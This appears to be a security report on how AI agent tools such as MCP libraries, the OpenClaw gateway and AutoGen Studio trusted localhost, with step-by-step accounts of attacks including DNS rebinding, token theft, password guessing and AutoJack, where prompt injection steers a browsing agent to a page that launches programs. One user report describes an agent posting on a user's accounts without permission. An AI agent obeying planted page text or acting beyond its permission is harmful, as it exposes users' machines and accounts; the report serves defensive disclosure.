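| Go | 1 April 2026 | 1.4.0 | On by default for connections that arrive through localhost |
| Java | 7 April 2026 | 1.0.0 | Origin check added, but off by default in the change that introduced it |
| Rust | 29 April 2026 | 1.4.0 | Host check on by default, Origin check left for later |

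The TypeScript developers knew about the rule. Before the December notice, their library already had an option to check both headers, with instructions to turn it on when running a server locally. *Implement DNS Rebinding Protections per spec*, the GitHub proposal for this option, gives "backwards compatibility" as the reason for leaving it off by default. Its contributor, ddworken, wanted to avoid breaking existing applications but said the project should ideally find a way to enable the protection by default.

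The concern was reasonable, because a library's maintainers can't know every host name people legitimately use to reach a server, and an update that adds a strict check may lock some of those people out. But developers had to turn on the option themselves, and they were the people least likely to know they needed it. A developer who had never heard of DNS rebinding could follow the rest of the instructions, see the server work, and have no protection against the attack.

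The eventual solution was to enable the check only for servers on localhost, where the right names are predictable. The TypeScript and Python libraries do this when a developer creates a server in the usual way. Developers who assemble a server from lower-level parts still have to add the check themselves.

The Go library goes further by checking the local address of each incoming connection, according to a description of the change on GitHub. If a request comes in through localhost but its Host header contains something else, the library refuses it. This works even when the server listens on every network interface, and developers only need to install the update, without changing their code.

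Java developers may have to do more than install the fixed version. Kehrlann (2026) added an Origin check to the Java library in a change merged on 5 February 2026, but there was no Host check yet. The default also stayed "permissive", so unless a later change altered it, the fixed version checks nothing until the developer configures it. Sources differ on which version has the fix, with Snyk's *Origin Validation Error Affecting io.modelcontextprotocol.sdk:mcp-core package* (2026) giving 0.18.0 instead of 1.0.0. Snyk credits the discovery to Jonathan Leitschuh, who had found the Zoom flaw seven years earlier. Servers built with Spring AI, a framework that does its own Origin checks, were not vulnerable.

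The Java library had a second problem, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-34237* (2026) dates to 30 March. It always sent the CORS header that lets any website read the response. Corgea's *MCP Java SDK has a Hardcoded Wildcard CORS* describes how a page could open a connection to the server, read the session ID in the reply and use it to send commands. The attacker didn't need DNS rebinding, because the header had already removed the protection that rebinding gets around. The Python library never sent this header.

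The Rust library's developers chose to check only the Host header. DaleSeo correctly argues that this is enough to stop DNS rebinding, since a page can't forge the header. But the check doesn't stop requests from a page that addresses the server directly as 127.0.0.1. Against such a page, the server relies on the browser's preflight or on authentication. The library also still doesn't fully meet the specification, which names the Origin header.

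### More cases after the first fixes

The official Ruby library had the same flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-63118* records that the library checked neither header before version 0.23.0. DevGuard's *GHSA-rjr6-rcgv-9m7m* (2026) dates the notice to 30 July 2026, nearly eight months after the TypeScript and Python notices.

A week earlier, the Python library had needed another notice, for a deprecated WebSocket transport that was not in the specification. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026) explains that this transport accepted every connection without looking at the headers, because nobody had connected it to the checks that the other transports used. Version 1.28.1 made those checks available, but developers still have to switch them on. The library's second major version removes the transport. Few servers were at risk, since developers had to add the transport deliberately, but the case shows that a safe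 default on one route into a program doesn't extend to the others.

Unofficial libraries needed their own fixes. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026), published on 27 August, versions of mcp-go, an unofficial Go library, before 0.56.0 accepted any request that arrived over loopback, regardless of the host name it gave. The official Go library had been fixed months earlier, but that fix didn't protect mcp-go users.

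Some projects still put compatibility first. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes an MCP server whose users originally had no way to restrict host names. Version 0.25.0 added a setting for this, but it allows every host by default, just as the existing origin setting allows every origin. The server now warns at startup if either setting is fully open, but a user who starts it from a script may never see the warning.

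### What the current specification requires

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol keeps the Origin rule, which requires servers to answer an invalid origin with error code 403 ("Forbidden"). It still recommends authentication but does not require it. Two changes in the revision also affect what a web page can do.

First, clients now send every message by POST. Earlier versions of Streamable HTTP also accepted GET requests, from which browsers often omit the Origin header. The rule only requires a server to refuse a request if its Origin header is present and wrong, so a server following it could accept a GET request with no header. Browsers include the header in POST requests, so every message from a rebinding page now includes the page's origin.

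Second, every request must carry several custom headers, including one with the protocol version. The specification introduces most of them so that intermediate systems can route messages without reading the contents. A server that requires these headers also gets some protection against forged requests, because a page on another site can't add a custom header without triggering a preflight. However, a server may still accept older clients that leave out the version header, and DNS rebinding avoids the preflight.

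### How many MCP servers check who is calling?

The library notices identify a dangerous default but give no count of exposed servers. In 2026, Huang and colleagues conducted a broader survey of what they call caller identity confusion, in which a server carries out a request without confirming that this particular caller has permission.

One example of a confused deputy, in Hardy's sense, is a server that connects an agent to the workplace chat service Slack. The server logs in once at startup and uses that login for every request. Anyone who can call the server can therefore read and post messages as the user without seeing the password or token. Because the credentials are valid, Slack can't distinguish these requests from the user's own.

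The researchers collected 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript and built a program, MCPAuthChecker, to analyse them. For each tool a server offers, the program traces the code from where execution begins to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for a permission check along the way. If there is one but its effect is unclear, the program runs the server and tries the tool.

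The paper classed 2,846 servers as insecure, or 46.4 percent of the whole sample. Its breakdown by category adds up to only 5,400 servers, and the insecure ones make up about 53 percent of those. In the same breakdown, 1,279 servers had tools with no permission check at all. Others checked once and stored the result, or checked only some of the calls.

Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, 43 were insecure. That group is too small to show that popular servers are worse than others, but it is evidence that the problem isn't limited to obscure hobby projects. In a separate look at 87 popular MCP-related projects, the researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

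The researchers checked MCPAuthChecker's results against their own inspection of 100 projects. Its detection of permission checks had a recall of 92 percent for Python and 90 percent for the other two languages, with false positive rates between 4 and 5 percent. Errors of that size wouldn't change the overall findings.

The 46.4 percent figure measures how often servers fail to tie permission to a caller. The share that a website could command is unknown, because the sample includes stdio servers, which a page can't contact directly, and the study didn't test Origin or Host checks. A server that failed the study's test might still refuse every request from a website, and one that passed might have a faulty list of trusted origins.

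Huang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the library cases. In an ordinary web application, the program that the user logs in to passes on their identity with each request. In an agent, the request comes from a language model, which can't reliably do this. The protocol doesn't prescribe how a server should connect a stored permission to a caller, so each developer has to decide, and many trust every call once the user has logged in.

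### A written rule with no visible effect

The Origin rule was explicit, and the maintainers of the official libraries almost certainly knew about it. But the check was easy to leave out because its absence causes no trouble in normal use. The dashboard loads, the tools respond and the developer's own tests pass. The fault appears only when a hostile page sends a request, which ordinary testing doesn't include.

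Each project therefore had to remember the rule, write the check and decide whether to turn it on. The maintainers of the official libraries all worked from the same protocol specification, but still published their notices over eight months.

Shared tests can spare individual developers some of this work. Kehrlann's change to the Java library also updated its conformance tests, which automatically check whether the library follows the specification. A test can send a request with a bad Origin header and fail if the server accepts it, which shows developers that the check is missing. But Cline's kanban server used its own WebSocket interface, so no MCP test would have covered it.

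## Why did OpenClaw need one fix after another?

OpenClaw's gateway, like Cline's kanban server, has its own WebSocket interface that no MCP test covers. OpenClaw's developers had to work out for themselves which callers to accept. Between January and May 2026, they changed the gateway's checks on callers in at least eight releases because researchers kept finding callers that the existing checks missed.

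*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces the project to November 2025, when it was called Clawdbot, and describes the gateway as its central control plane. The gateway listens on port 18789 of the loopback address. It accepts connections from the dashboard (a web page for controlling the agent), the command-line tool, the adapters for chat services such as Telegram, and the companion apps on the user's other devices. A client logs in with either a long random token or a password chosen by the user, states what type of client it is, and receives a set of permissions, up to full administrator rights. A device that connects for the first time normally needs the user's approval, a step called pairing. Some users reach the agent from elsewhere through a proxy, a server that checks people's logins and forwards their requests to the gateway.

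The table lists nine flaws in how OpenClaw decided which callers to accept. OpenClaw's version numbers are approximate release dates, so 2026.1.29 came out around 29 January 2026. A web page could exploit the first six flaws. In the published descriptions of the last three, the attacker already has a restricted account or some access to the user's machine or network.

| Fixed in | Flaw | Fix | What the fix left open |
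|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.1.29 | CVE-2026-25253: a link made the dashboard send its token to an attacker | The dashboard asks before connecting to a new gateway address | Websites could still open connections to the gateway and try to log in |
| 2026.2.1 | The browser relay accepted connections from any website | The relay requires a secret | OpenClaw's other local services |
| 2026.2.14 | CVE-2026-26317: the browser-control service obeyed requests from any website | The service refuses state-changing requests from other sites | The gateway itself |
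| 2026.2.25 | CVE-2026-32025 (ClawJacked): a page could guess the gateway's password without limit | Origin checks, guess limits and pairing approval for more browser connections | Connections through a proxy, and automatic pairing for the dashboard |
| 2026.3.11 | CVE-2026-32302: WebSocket connections through a trusted proxy skipped the Origin check | The check covers every browser WebSocket | Ordinary HTTP requests through a proxy |
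| 2026.3.31 | CVE-2026-41347: those HTTP requests had no Origin check | The check covers them too | Local programs could still pose as the proxy |
| 2026.5.18 | CVE-2026-53832: a local program could forge the proxy's identity header | The gateway refuses such headers from loopback by default | Users with a proxy on the same machine have to switch the exemption back on |
| 2026.5.18 | CVE-2026-53821: a restricted user could claim administrator rights | The server no longer grants rights because a client claims them | A setting that turns off device authentication also bypasses the fix |
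| 2026.5.22 | CVE-2026-53817: a caller could pass as local and get automatic pairing | The gateway compares several signs of where a caller is | Being local apparently still earns automatic approval |

Each new flaw was on a route, or involved a kind of caller, that the previous fix had not addressed. As far as the advisories show, no earlier check failed on the route it covered.

### A link that gave away the token

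The January flaw combined a mistake in the dashboard with one in the gateway. The security company that reported it explains the attack in depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026):

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which opens the user's own OpenClaw dashboard in a background window. The link names the attacker's server as the gateway.
2. The dashboard saves that address, connects to it immediately and includes the user's token in its login message.
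3. The attacker's page, still open in the user's browser, opens a WebSocket to the real gateway on the user's computer and logs in with the stolen token.

The dashboard's mistake was spread over three files. One read the gateway's address from the link, another opened the connection, and the third attached the token. depthfirst points out that each operation was safe in isolation, which helps to explain why the developers missed the mistake.

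The gateway failed to check the Origin header when it accepted WebSocket connections. Most people run OpenClaw on loopback, where an attacker with a stolen token can't reach it from outside. The third step gets around this by connecting from inside the victim's browser, and the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* warned that loopback-only installations were vulnerable for this reason. The gateway also controlled the agent's safety settings, so an attacker with an administrator's token could weaken the protections meant to contain the agent.

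OpenClaw's developers fixed the leak by requiring the user to confirm before the dashboard connects to a new gateway address. This stops the attack at its second step, but only if the user notices something odd about the address.

The confirmation step protected only the dashboard. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the same mistake in two other parts of OpenClaw, the code that sends outgoing messages and the tools that the agent calls. Both accepted a gateway address from any source and would send the token there. An attacker who could influence the agent's tool calls could therefore collect the token without involving the dashboard. The developers fixed the agent's tools with an allowlist, which permits only the local gateway and any remote one in the user's configuration. An allowlist is safer than a confirmation step because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it would be awkward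 in the dashboard, where a user may have a good reason to enter a new address.

### Two smaller services with the same gap

OpenClaw also ran local services for controlling a web browser, and these had their own doors to guard.

The first endpoint to need a fix was a relay, listening on port 18792, for a Chrome extension that lets the agent use tabs in the user's everyday browser. Miggo's *GHSA mr32 vwc2 5j6h*, a copy of the security notice, says that the relay checked only whether a connection came from the loopback address. Any website could therefore connect while the extension was active, and could potentially read login cookies from the user's other tabs or run scripts in them. Version 2026.2.1 required a secret in a custom header, which blocks web pages because browsers don't let a page's script add custom headers to a WebSocket connection.

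The second service accepted ordinary HTTP requests to open tabs, start or stop the browser and change cookies. NVD's *CVE-2026-26317 Detail* records that any website could send them. From version 2026.2.14, the service rejects a state-changing request if its headers show that it came from another site. It checks the Origin header, Referer, which names the page that made the request, and Sec-Fetch-Site, which the browser sets to show whether the page and the destination belong to the same site.

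By mid-February, OpenClaw's developers knew about this kind of attack and had written two working defences against it, so ignorance can't explain why the gateway remained open to a similar attack for another eleven days.

### ClawJacked

The gateway had an Origin check by late February, but it covered only some clients. In an analysis of the ClawJacked flaw for Oasis Security, Luz found three weaknesses that an attacker could combine.

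The first problem was that the gateway decided whether to check the Origin header based on the client type the caller reported. It checked callers that identified themselves as the dashboard or the embedded chat widget, but not the command-line tool or the phone and desktop apps, since these don't run in a browser and normally have no web origin. A script on a web page could therefore bypass the check by identifying itself as the command-line tool, even though the Origin header contained the attacker's site.

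The gateway also exempted loopback callers from its limit on password guesses and didn't count or record their failed attempts. It automatically paired new devices that connected from loopback, so an attacker who had guessed the password didn't need the user to approve anything.

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, traces all this to the assumption that local access is inherently trustworthy. The assumption spared people using the real command-line tool and desktop app from having to approve their own devices or worry about locking themselves out. In a demonstration, the researchers used an unrelated website to guess the password, connect with full permissions and exchange messages with the agent, none of which would have been visible to the user.

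### How much the missing limit mattered

In Luz's tests, a script in a browser made more than 300 password guesses a second, even though each guess required a new connection, a challenge and response, and a digital signature. At that rate, trying a list of 10,000 passwords takes about 33 seconds.

For other callers, the gateway allowed ten attempts a minute and imposed a five-minute lockout on anyone who exceeded that. An attacker who kept triggering the lockout would need 1,000 rounds of ten guesses to get through the same list, which would take about 83 hours at five minutes a round.

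| What the attacker has to try | 300 guesses a second | Ten guesses, then five minutes' lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 100 common passwords | Under a second | About 50 minutes |
| 10,000 passwords | 33 seconds | 83 hours |
| 100,000 passwords | Under 6 minutes | 35 days |
| Every combination of eight lower-case letters | 22 years | About 200,000 years |
| Every 128-bit token | About 10²⁸ years | About 10³² years |

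An attacker could do better than the right-hand column by making only ten guesses a minute, which would never trigger the lockout. The list of 10,000 would then take about 17 hours, and the victim would have to keep the malicious page open the whole time, whereas 33 seconds is an ordinary visit. The limit would not have protected someone whose password was among the first ten guesses.

The attack worked only on gateways that used a password. A random 128-bit token has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing it, even with no limit on attempts (see the last row of the table).

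Oasis Security writes that a human-chosen password "doesn't stand a chance". OpenClaw's maintainers were more restrained, calling the flaw "serious, but conditional" in their advisory, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25469 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reproduces. The user had to open a malicious page, the gateway had to be using a password and the password had to be guessable. The time needed to guess a password supports both descriptions. Most people choose passwords that appear on lists, which an attacker would have guessed within minutes, but eight random letters would have taken years. The flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 reflects these conditions, and is well below the 9.6 for Cline's kanban server, which had no password.

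The maintainers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of receiving the report. It had a part for each weakness:

- The gateway checks the Origin header of any browser that connects to it directly, whatever type of client the caller claims to be.
- It limits password guesses from browsers, even when they connect from loopback.
- It stops pairing browser clients automatically, except for the dashboard.

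Several accounts of ClawJacked give it the number CVE-2026-25253, which belongs to the January flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) links the correct number to OpenClaw's advisory about password guessing, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26406 · Openclaw · Openclaw* (2026) credits Luz under that number. Someone who looked up the wrong number could conclude that version 2026.1.29 was safe, but ClawJacked wasn't fixed until 2026.2.25.

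### The exemption for proxies

OpenClaw has a trusted-proxy mode for people who reach their gateway through a proxy. The proxy checks the user's login and adds a header with the user's name to each request. The gateway accepts that name without requiring its own token or password.

The February fix deliberately left this mode alone. In the advisory, the maintainers noted that connections forwarded by a trusted proxy "remain supported", without the new Origin check. They probably wanted to avoid locking people out, since a dashboard that someone opens through a proxy has a different origin from one on their own machine. Two weeks later they published a new advisory, OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026), about an attack through that exemption:

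1. A user who is logged in to the proxy opens the attacker's page.
2. The page opens a WebSocket to the proxy's address. The proxy recognises the user's login and forwards the connection to the gateway with the user's name attached.
3. The gateway receives an Origin header with the attacker's site in it, along with the headers that the proxy has added. Because the proxy's headers are there, it skips the Origin check and opens a session in the user's name.

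The proxy is a confused deputy in this attack. It correctly identifies the user, but the attacker's page made the request.

In a test, the attacker's page obtained administrator rights and read the gateway's configuration. Administrators could list the websites allowed to connect to OpenClaw, but the gateway never checked that list for these connections. The flaw, CVE-2026-32302, has a severity score of 8.1. Since version 2026.3.11, the gateway has checked the origin of every WebSocket connection from a browser, with or without a proxy.

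The gateway accepts some commands over ordinary HTTP as well as over WebSockets, and in trusted-proxy mode it didn't check the origin of the HTTP requests either. NVD's *CVE-2026-41347 Detail* classifies this flaw as cross-site request forgery. The developers added the missing check in version 2026.3.31, twenty days after adding the one for WebSockets.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32314 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 7.1, which is high severity, but OpenClaw's maintainers rated it medium because it affected only installations where a proxy authenticates the user. When the gateway requires a shared secret instead, a forged request fails because the attacker's page doesn't have the secret. This is a fair argument about how many people were at risk. In trusted-proxy mode, though, the proxy attached the user's identity to any request the browser sent, so only the Origin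 check could separate the user's commands from a stranger's.

### Posing as a proxy or a local device

The flaws that the developers fixed in May had less to do with web pages, but two of them again involved treating the loopback address as proof of identity.

In trusted-proxy mode, the gateway accepts a user's name only from addresses on a list of trusted proxies. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains that people who run the proxy on the same computer as the gateway have to put 127.0.0.1 on the list, and every other program on that computer can connect from the same address. Any of those programs could connect directly to the gateway and pose as the administrator by supplying the right name. A page on another site couldn't easily do this, because adding the header that carries the name would trigger a preflight.

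Since version 2026.5.18, the gateway has refused such requests from loopback unless the administrator turns on an option to allow them. People who run a proxy on the same machine still need that option. SecureLayer7 advises them to also require a second header that the proxy always sends and that another program can't easily forge, such as a signed statement.

The same release fixed CVE-2026-53821. When a client opened a WebSocket in trusted-proxy mode, it could list the permissions it wanted, and the gateway granted them for the whole connection without checking what the user was entitled to. A user with a restricted account could therefore get administrator rights by asking for them. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53821* describes the new rule, under which the client's list can reduce its permissions but can't add to them.

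The maintainers seem to have had a clue to this flaw in March. In their advisory on the proxy exemption, they mentioned that a proxied connection could keep the permissions it had requested, but they treated the Origin check as the missing barrier. Adding the check kept strangers' web pages out but didn't stop legitimate users from requesting more permissions than they should have.

Version 2026.5.22 followed four days later and fixed another flaw in automatic pairing. The February fix had ended automatic pairing for browser clients other than the dashboard, and the new flaw was in the dashboard's own pairing process. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53817: openclaw Control UI Locality Spoofing to Admin Token Mint*, the gateway used the caller's network address and proxy headers to decide whether the caller was local, but didn't check that the two agreed. An attacker could fake one of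 them and receive a permanent administrator's token for their own device. The token kept working even if the owner changed the gateway's shared token.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026) adds that the attacker needed enough network access or login rights to reach the pairing process. A random website therefore couldn't exploit the flaw, but an attacker who already had limited access could use it to gain lasting control.

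### After May

Advisories continued through the summer, mostly about other parts of the system. In July, INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, published *CVE-2026-62197* (2026), on a flaw in how OpenClaw looks for browsers to control. A caller with few permissions could use it to reach network addresses that OpenClaw's policy was supposed to block. In September, OffSeq's *OpenClaw for iOS versions >= 2026.7.1 and < 2026.8.11 do not enforce saved Gateway TLS pins* (2026) covered a flaw in the iPhone app. The app saves a record of the gateway's certificate to recognise the same gateway next time, but its dashboard view didn't enforce the match. Here the client failed to check the gateway, the reverse of the earlier problem.

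In August, a web-page attack appeared in software built around OpenClaw. NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a package for deploying OpenClaw, and it can use Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own hardware. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that when Ollama ran on the Windows side of such a setup, its control endpoint had no login. A web page could use DNS rebinding to reach that endpoint and plant lasting instructions in the model the agent relied on. The gateway's new checks would not apply because the page would never contact the gateway.

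### What 470 advisories count

The nine flaws in the table are a small selection. Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, collected 470 security advisories about OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. The advisories came in three waves: 73 by 16 February, another 150 by the end of that month, and 247 more by mid-April. During the second wave, researchers reported new flaws faster than the developers could fix those from the first.

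The study sorts each advisory by the component where the vulnerable operation takes place. It compares the full collection with a February snapshot of 190 advisories.

| Component | February snapshot | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's WebSocket interface | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Adapters for messaging services | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Rules for approving commands | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
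| Tools that the agent calls | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Everything else | 29 (15.3%) | 84 (17.9%) |

The gateway went from joint second place to first. It also had more critical or high-severity advisories than any other component, with 7 critical and 47 high. Suwansathit and colleagues consider it the riskiest part of the system because every other component depends on it to decide whom to trust.

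The figure of 121 covers all flaws in the gateway's interface, not just those a web page could exploit. It includes, for example, permission errors that only an existing user could abuse. Some web-reachable flaws are in other categories. The study counts ten advisories about browser control among the agent's tools, including relays without authentication and missing protection against forged requests, the kinds of mistake that OpenClaw fixed in early and mid-February. These categories alone therefore don't show how many flaws were web-reachable. The growth from 40 to 121 could also mean that more people were looking for flaws, which would make it a poor measure of whether the gateway's code was getting worse.

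According to the study, OpenClaw needed repeated fixes because it made trust decisions separately in each component, and often at each place in the code where a request arrived. A fix in one place had no effect on the others. The table of nine flaws fits this explanation well, since the developers added an Origin check to the browser-control service, then to more of the gateway's direct connections, then to its proxied WebSockets and then to its proxied HTTP requests.

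The same thing happened in the adapters for messaging services, where no web page was involved. Each adapter has a list of people who may give the agent orders. In thirteen advisories, the adapter identified those people by a name that someone else could take. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, anyone could set their display name to match a permitted user's and start commanding the agent. The Telegram adapter had a similar flaw, and its automated tests confirmed that a permitted username was accepted, because the developers regarded this as a feature. When they fixed the flaw, they kept the test and reversed its expected result.

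Ten more advisories concerned adapters that accepted messages without verifying the sending service's signature. Many of these adapters had explicit exceptions for loopback addresses or proxies, much like the gateway's. In the adapter for the telephone service Twilio, the exception was an option described in its documentation as "less secure".

Suwansathit and colleagues base this close reading largely on the February snapshot, so it may not describe the later advisories as well. They recommend checking every command at a single point, using full information about who started it. They also recommend one shared function for identifying senders. They argue that developers would have had to write and audit this function only once, and that it would have prevented all thirteen name-matching flaws.

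### What users reported

Unlike the advisories, which report researchers' findings, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) uses Reddit posts and public GitHub issues to examine the views of people running OpenClaw. The study began with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. The reviewers also kept 180 of the 358 GitHub issues with a security label.

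The researchers then matched each report to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A single report could describe several weaknesses, and they counted 521 in total, of 59 types. Access control problems were the largest group, with 184 (35.3 percent). Exposure of sensitive data came next at 18.4 percent, then injection, which includes prompt injection, at 16.7 percent.

These are reports, and the researchers did not confirm that anyone could exploit the weaknesses. For example, they counted a Reddit post that mentions more than 900 exposed gateways leaking keys and chats, but did not confirm the number. Access control is also a broad group that includes gateways left open to the internet, weak passwords, and an agent that sent messages on a user's Discord and Instagram accounts without permission. The 35.3 percent is therefore not directly comparable to the gateway's 25.7 percent in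 the Texas A&M study. Still, decisions about who may do what were a leading source of trouble in both studies, whether researchers or users described it.

Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 pieces of security advice from the Reddit comments. The most common, at 27 percent, was to give the agent as little access as possible, for instance with a GitHub token that can only propose changes. Such limits would have reduced the damage from most of the flaws in the table. Another 10 percent of the advice was to keep the agent off the public network. This helps protect against strangers who scan the internet for open gateways, but it would not have stopped ClawJacked, which worked on a gateway that listened only on loopback.

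## What changes when the agent itself opens the web page?

Every web-page attack described so far began with a person opening the attacker's page. A browsing agent is an AI agent that can open the page itself, often in a headless browser, which has no visible window. If the agent runs on the same computer as a control endpoint, its browser can connect to that endpoint just as the user's browser can. If the agent's browser runs on a vendor's servers, it can't reach the user's loopback address, but it may be able to reach services on the machine where it runs.

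### Visits that nobody watches

*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes how a browsing agent works. The agent's software extracts the text and structure of a page, or takes a screenshot, and gives this to a language model together with the user's task. The model picks an action, such as going to an address, typing into a field or submitting a form. The software carries it out and gives the model the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete.

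Each page may therefore influence where the agent goes next. To reach a person's browser, an attacker has to either get the person to follow a link or buy an advertisement on a page the person already visits. With an agent, a sentence in a comment under a news article may be enough, if the model treats it as an instruction and opens the address it contains. The comment needs no script, so the attack can work even though news sites normally strip scripts from readers' comments.

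A person might also notice something odd and close the tab. Some defences depend on a person noticing, such as the OpenClaw dashboard's request that the user confirm a new gateway address. Nobody sees that request in a headless browser. If the agent can click buttons, the model that followed the attacker's link may also answer it.

The permission prompts that some browsers now show for local connections have the same limitation. In *LangGraph CLI cors issue*, a forum thread, a developer complains that a website for building agents can no longer connect to the agent server on their computer. The browser gives the error "Permission was denied for this request to access the unknown address space". A person who sees this message can investigate and decide whether to allow the connection.

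When an agent's browser runs unattended, nobody is there to answer a permission prompt. The browser may refuse the connection, which would be safe. But the agent's developer may have installed an older browser that never prompts, or granted the permission in advance so that tasks don't stall. An agent's browser can therefore be less protected than the user's own.

### AutoJack

On 18 June 2026, Microsoft published an attack it named AutoJack, which uses a browsing agent in this way. The attack targeted AutoGen Studio, a web interface for trying out agents built with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's toolkit for multi-agent systems. Microsoft's project description, *AutoGen Studio*, calls it a research prototype and warns against using it in production.

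Developers can connect their agents to MCP servers in AutoGen Studio, so it needs a way to launch those servers. As in MCP Inspector, an endpoint on the local machine did this job. It accepted WebSocket connections, and Microsoft identified three weaknesses in it:

- **It trusted localhost.** By Microsoft's account, the endpoint accepted a connection only if the Origin header named `http://127.0.0.1` or `http://localhost`, and a page in the agent's browser could pass this check.
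- **It required no login.** AutoGen Studio could make users sign in through GitHub, Microsoft or Firebase, but the code that enforced this skipped all MCP addresses. Its developers expected the WebSocket endpoint to do its own check, and nobody wrote one.
- **It ran whatever program the caller named.** The connection request contained a program and its arguments. The endpoint started that program without checking that it was an MCP server.

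The second weakness was that each piece of code relied on the other to check authentication, so neither did. A careful user could turn on authentication, see the login page, and still have an open endpoint.

To test the whole chain, the researchers built a small app called Web Content Summarizer. Its user enters an address, and an AutoGen agent opens the page and summarizes it. The attack ran as follows:

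1. The developer starts AutoGen Studio on port 8081 and opens the summarizer on the same computer.
2. The developer gives the summarizer the address of the attacker's page.
3. The agent's browsing tool, MultimodalWebSurfer, loads the page in a headless browser.
4. A script on the page opens a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio and names a program to run. The researchers chose the Windows calculator, which is harmless and easy to see.
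5. AutoGen Studio launches the calculator under the developer's account, within seconds of the page loading.

The model made no mistake in this demonstration, because the developer asked for a summary of a page and the agent opened it. The attacker needs prompt injection only to bring the agent to a page that the user didn't choose. Once the page is open, its script carries out the attack, and the model may receive no sign of the connection the script makes. Microsoft acknowledges that Prompt Shields, the filter it sells to detect planted instructions, can't intercept the script. Training a model to resist planted text can't stop the script either.

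The Hacker News reports that Microsoft knew of no real attacks that used the flaw.

### The fix and Microsoft's general lesson

AutoGen's maintainers had fixed the endpoint in commit b047730 on 11 March 2026, three months before the announcement. AutoGen Studio's own page now has to submit the program and its arguments in an ordinary HTTP request. The server stores them under a random identifier, and the WebSocket endpoint accepts only a stored identifier. The maintainers also removed MCP addresses from the list of those that skip the login check.

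With both changes, a script on another site can no longer put a command in the WebSocket request or attack the endpoint by sending requests alone. It would first have to send the HTTP request and then, assuming the server picks the identifier and returns it, read the reply. The same-origin policy normally blocks that read.

If the user leaves authentication off, though, a program outside the browser could presumably still make both requests. As Microsoft describes it, the fix also doesn't limit which programs the endpoint can start, although the post advises other developers to add such a limit.

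Microsoft expects the same combination elsewhere: a development tool with a powerful local endpoint, a check that trusts localhost, and an agent on the same machine that opens arbitrary pages. When all three are present, it writes, "localhost stops being a trust boundary". It recommends that developers authenticate every control endpoint regardless of where a request comes from, restrict dangerous operations such as starting programs, and run the agent under a different identity from their own. Microsoft sells products for several of these tasks, but developers can follow most of the advice without them.

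One of Microsoft's recommendations is that AutoGen Studio users listen only on loopback and block outside traffic to the port with a firewall. This would not have stopped AutoJack, which, like ClawJacked, needs no connection from another computer.

### Who had the vulnerable code

Microsoft says that the endpoint "was never included in a Python Package Index (PyPI) release". PyPI is the public repository from which most Python developers install software. The researchers downloaded the current stable version of AutoGen Studio, 0.4.2.2, and searched its 55 Python files. They found neither the endpoint's address nor the code for starting MCP servers, and concluded that only people who had built AutoGen Studio from source were exposed.

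The Hacker News checked two other builds on PyPI, the pre-releases 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable endpoint in both. The endpoint took the command directly from the request and did not authenticate the caller. Python's installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for them, so an ordinary installation was safe. But people who had installed either build were vulnerable, and nothing in Microsoft's post indicated this.

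The second of these builds dates from 23 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *autogenstudio*. The vulnerable code was on PyPI for more than seven months before the fix and almost eleven months before the announcement. When The Hacker News reported the vulnerability, the maintainers had not withdrawn either build or released a fixed package, so affected users had to install from source. The number of affected users is unknown. pepy.tech counts about 1.16 million downloads of AutoGen Studio across all versions.

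Microsoft's post hints that the summary "never released" was too simple. It quotes the code that skipped the login check for MCP addresses and places it "in the version on PyPI". That version can't be 0.4.2.2, because the researchers searched 0.4.2.2 and found no mention of those addresses, but it could well be one of the pre-releases. Microsoft's statement is accurate if "release" means a stable release. However, the developers most likely to have installed a pre-release were those who wanted the new MCP features.

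### Would an Origin check have let the page through?

The first weakness in Microsoft's list is harder to explain than the other two. Microsoft agrees that the check would stop a malicious page in an ordinary browser tab, because the Origin header would identify the attacker's site. But it argues that an agent's browser is different because the browser is a process on the workstation, and "anything it loads inherits the localhost identity".

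Barth defines an origin by the address of the content, regardless of which machine displays it. For WebSockets, Fette's official standard requires a browser to send the origin of the "context in which the code establishing the connection is running", which here is the attacker's page. WHATWG's *Fetch* has since taken over the rules for the Origin header. Baku's Firefox bug report, *origin header should not be set for GET and HEAD requests*, quotes the rule that the browser adds the header to every WebSocket request. None of these rules makes an exception for a browser without a window.

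If the attacker's page is at `http://attacker.example`, the request in the fourth step of the demonstration should look like this to AutoGen Studio:

| Part of the request | Value | Would it differ in the user's own browser? |
|---|---|---|
| Network address of the caller | 127.0.0.1 | No |
| Host header | `localhost:8081` | No |
| Origin header | `http://attacker.example` | No |

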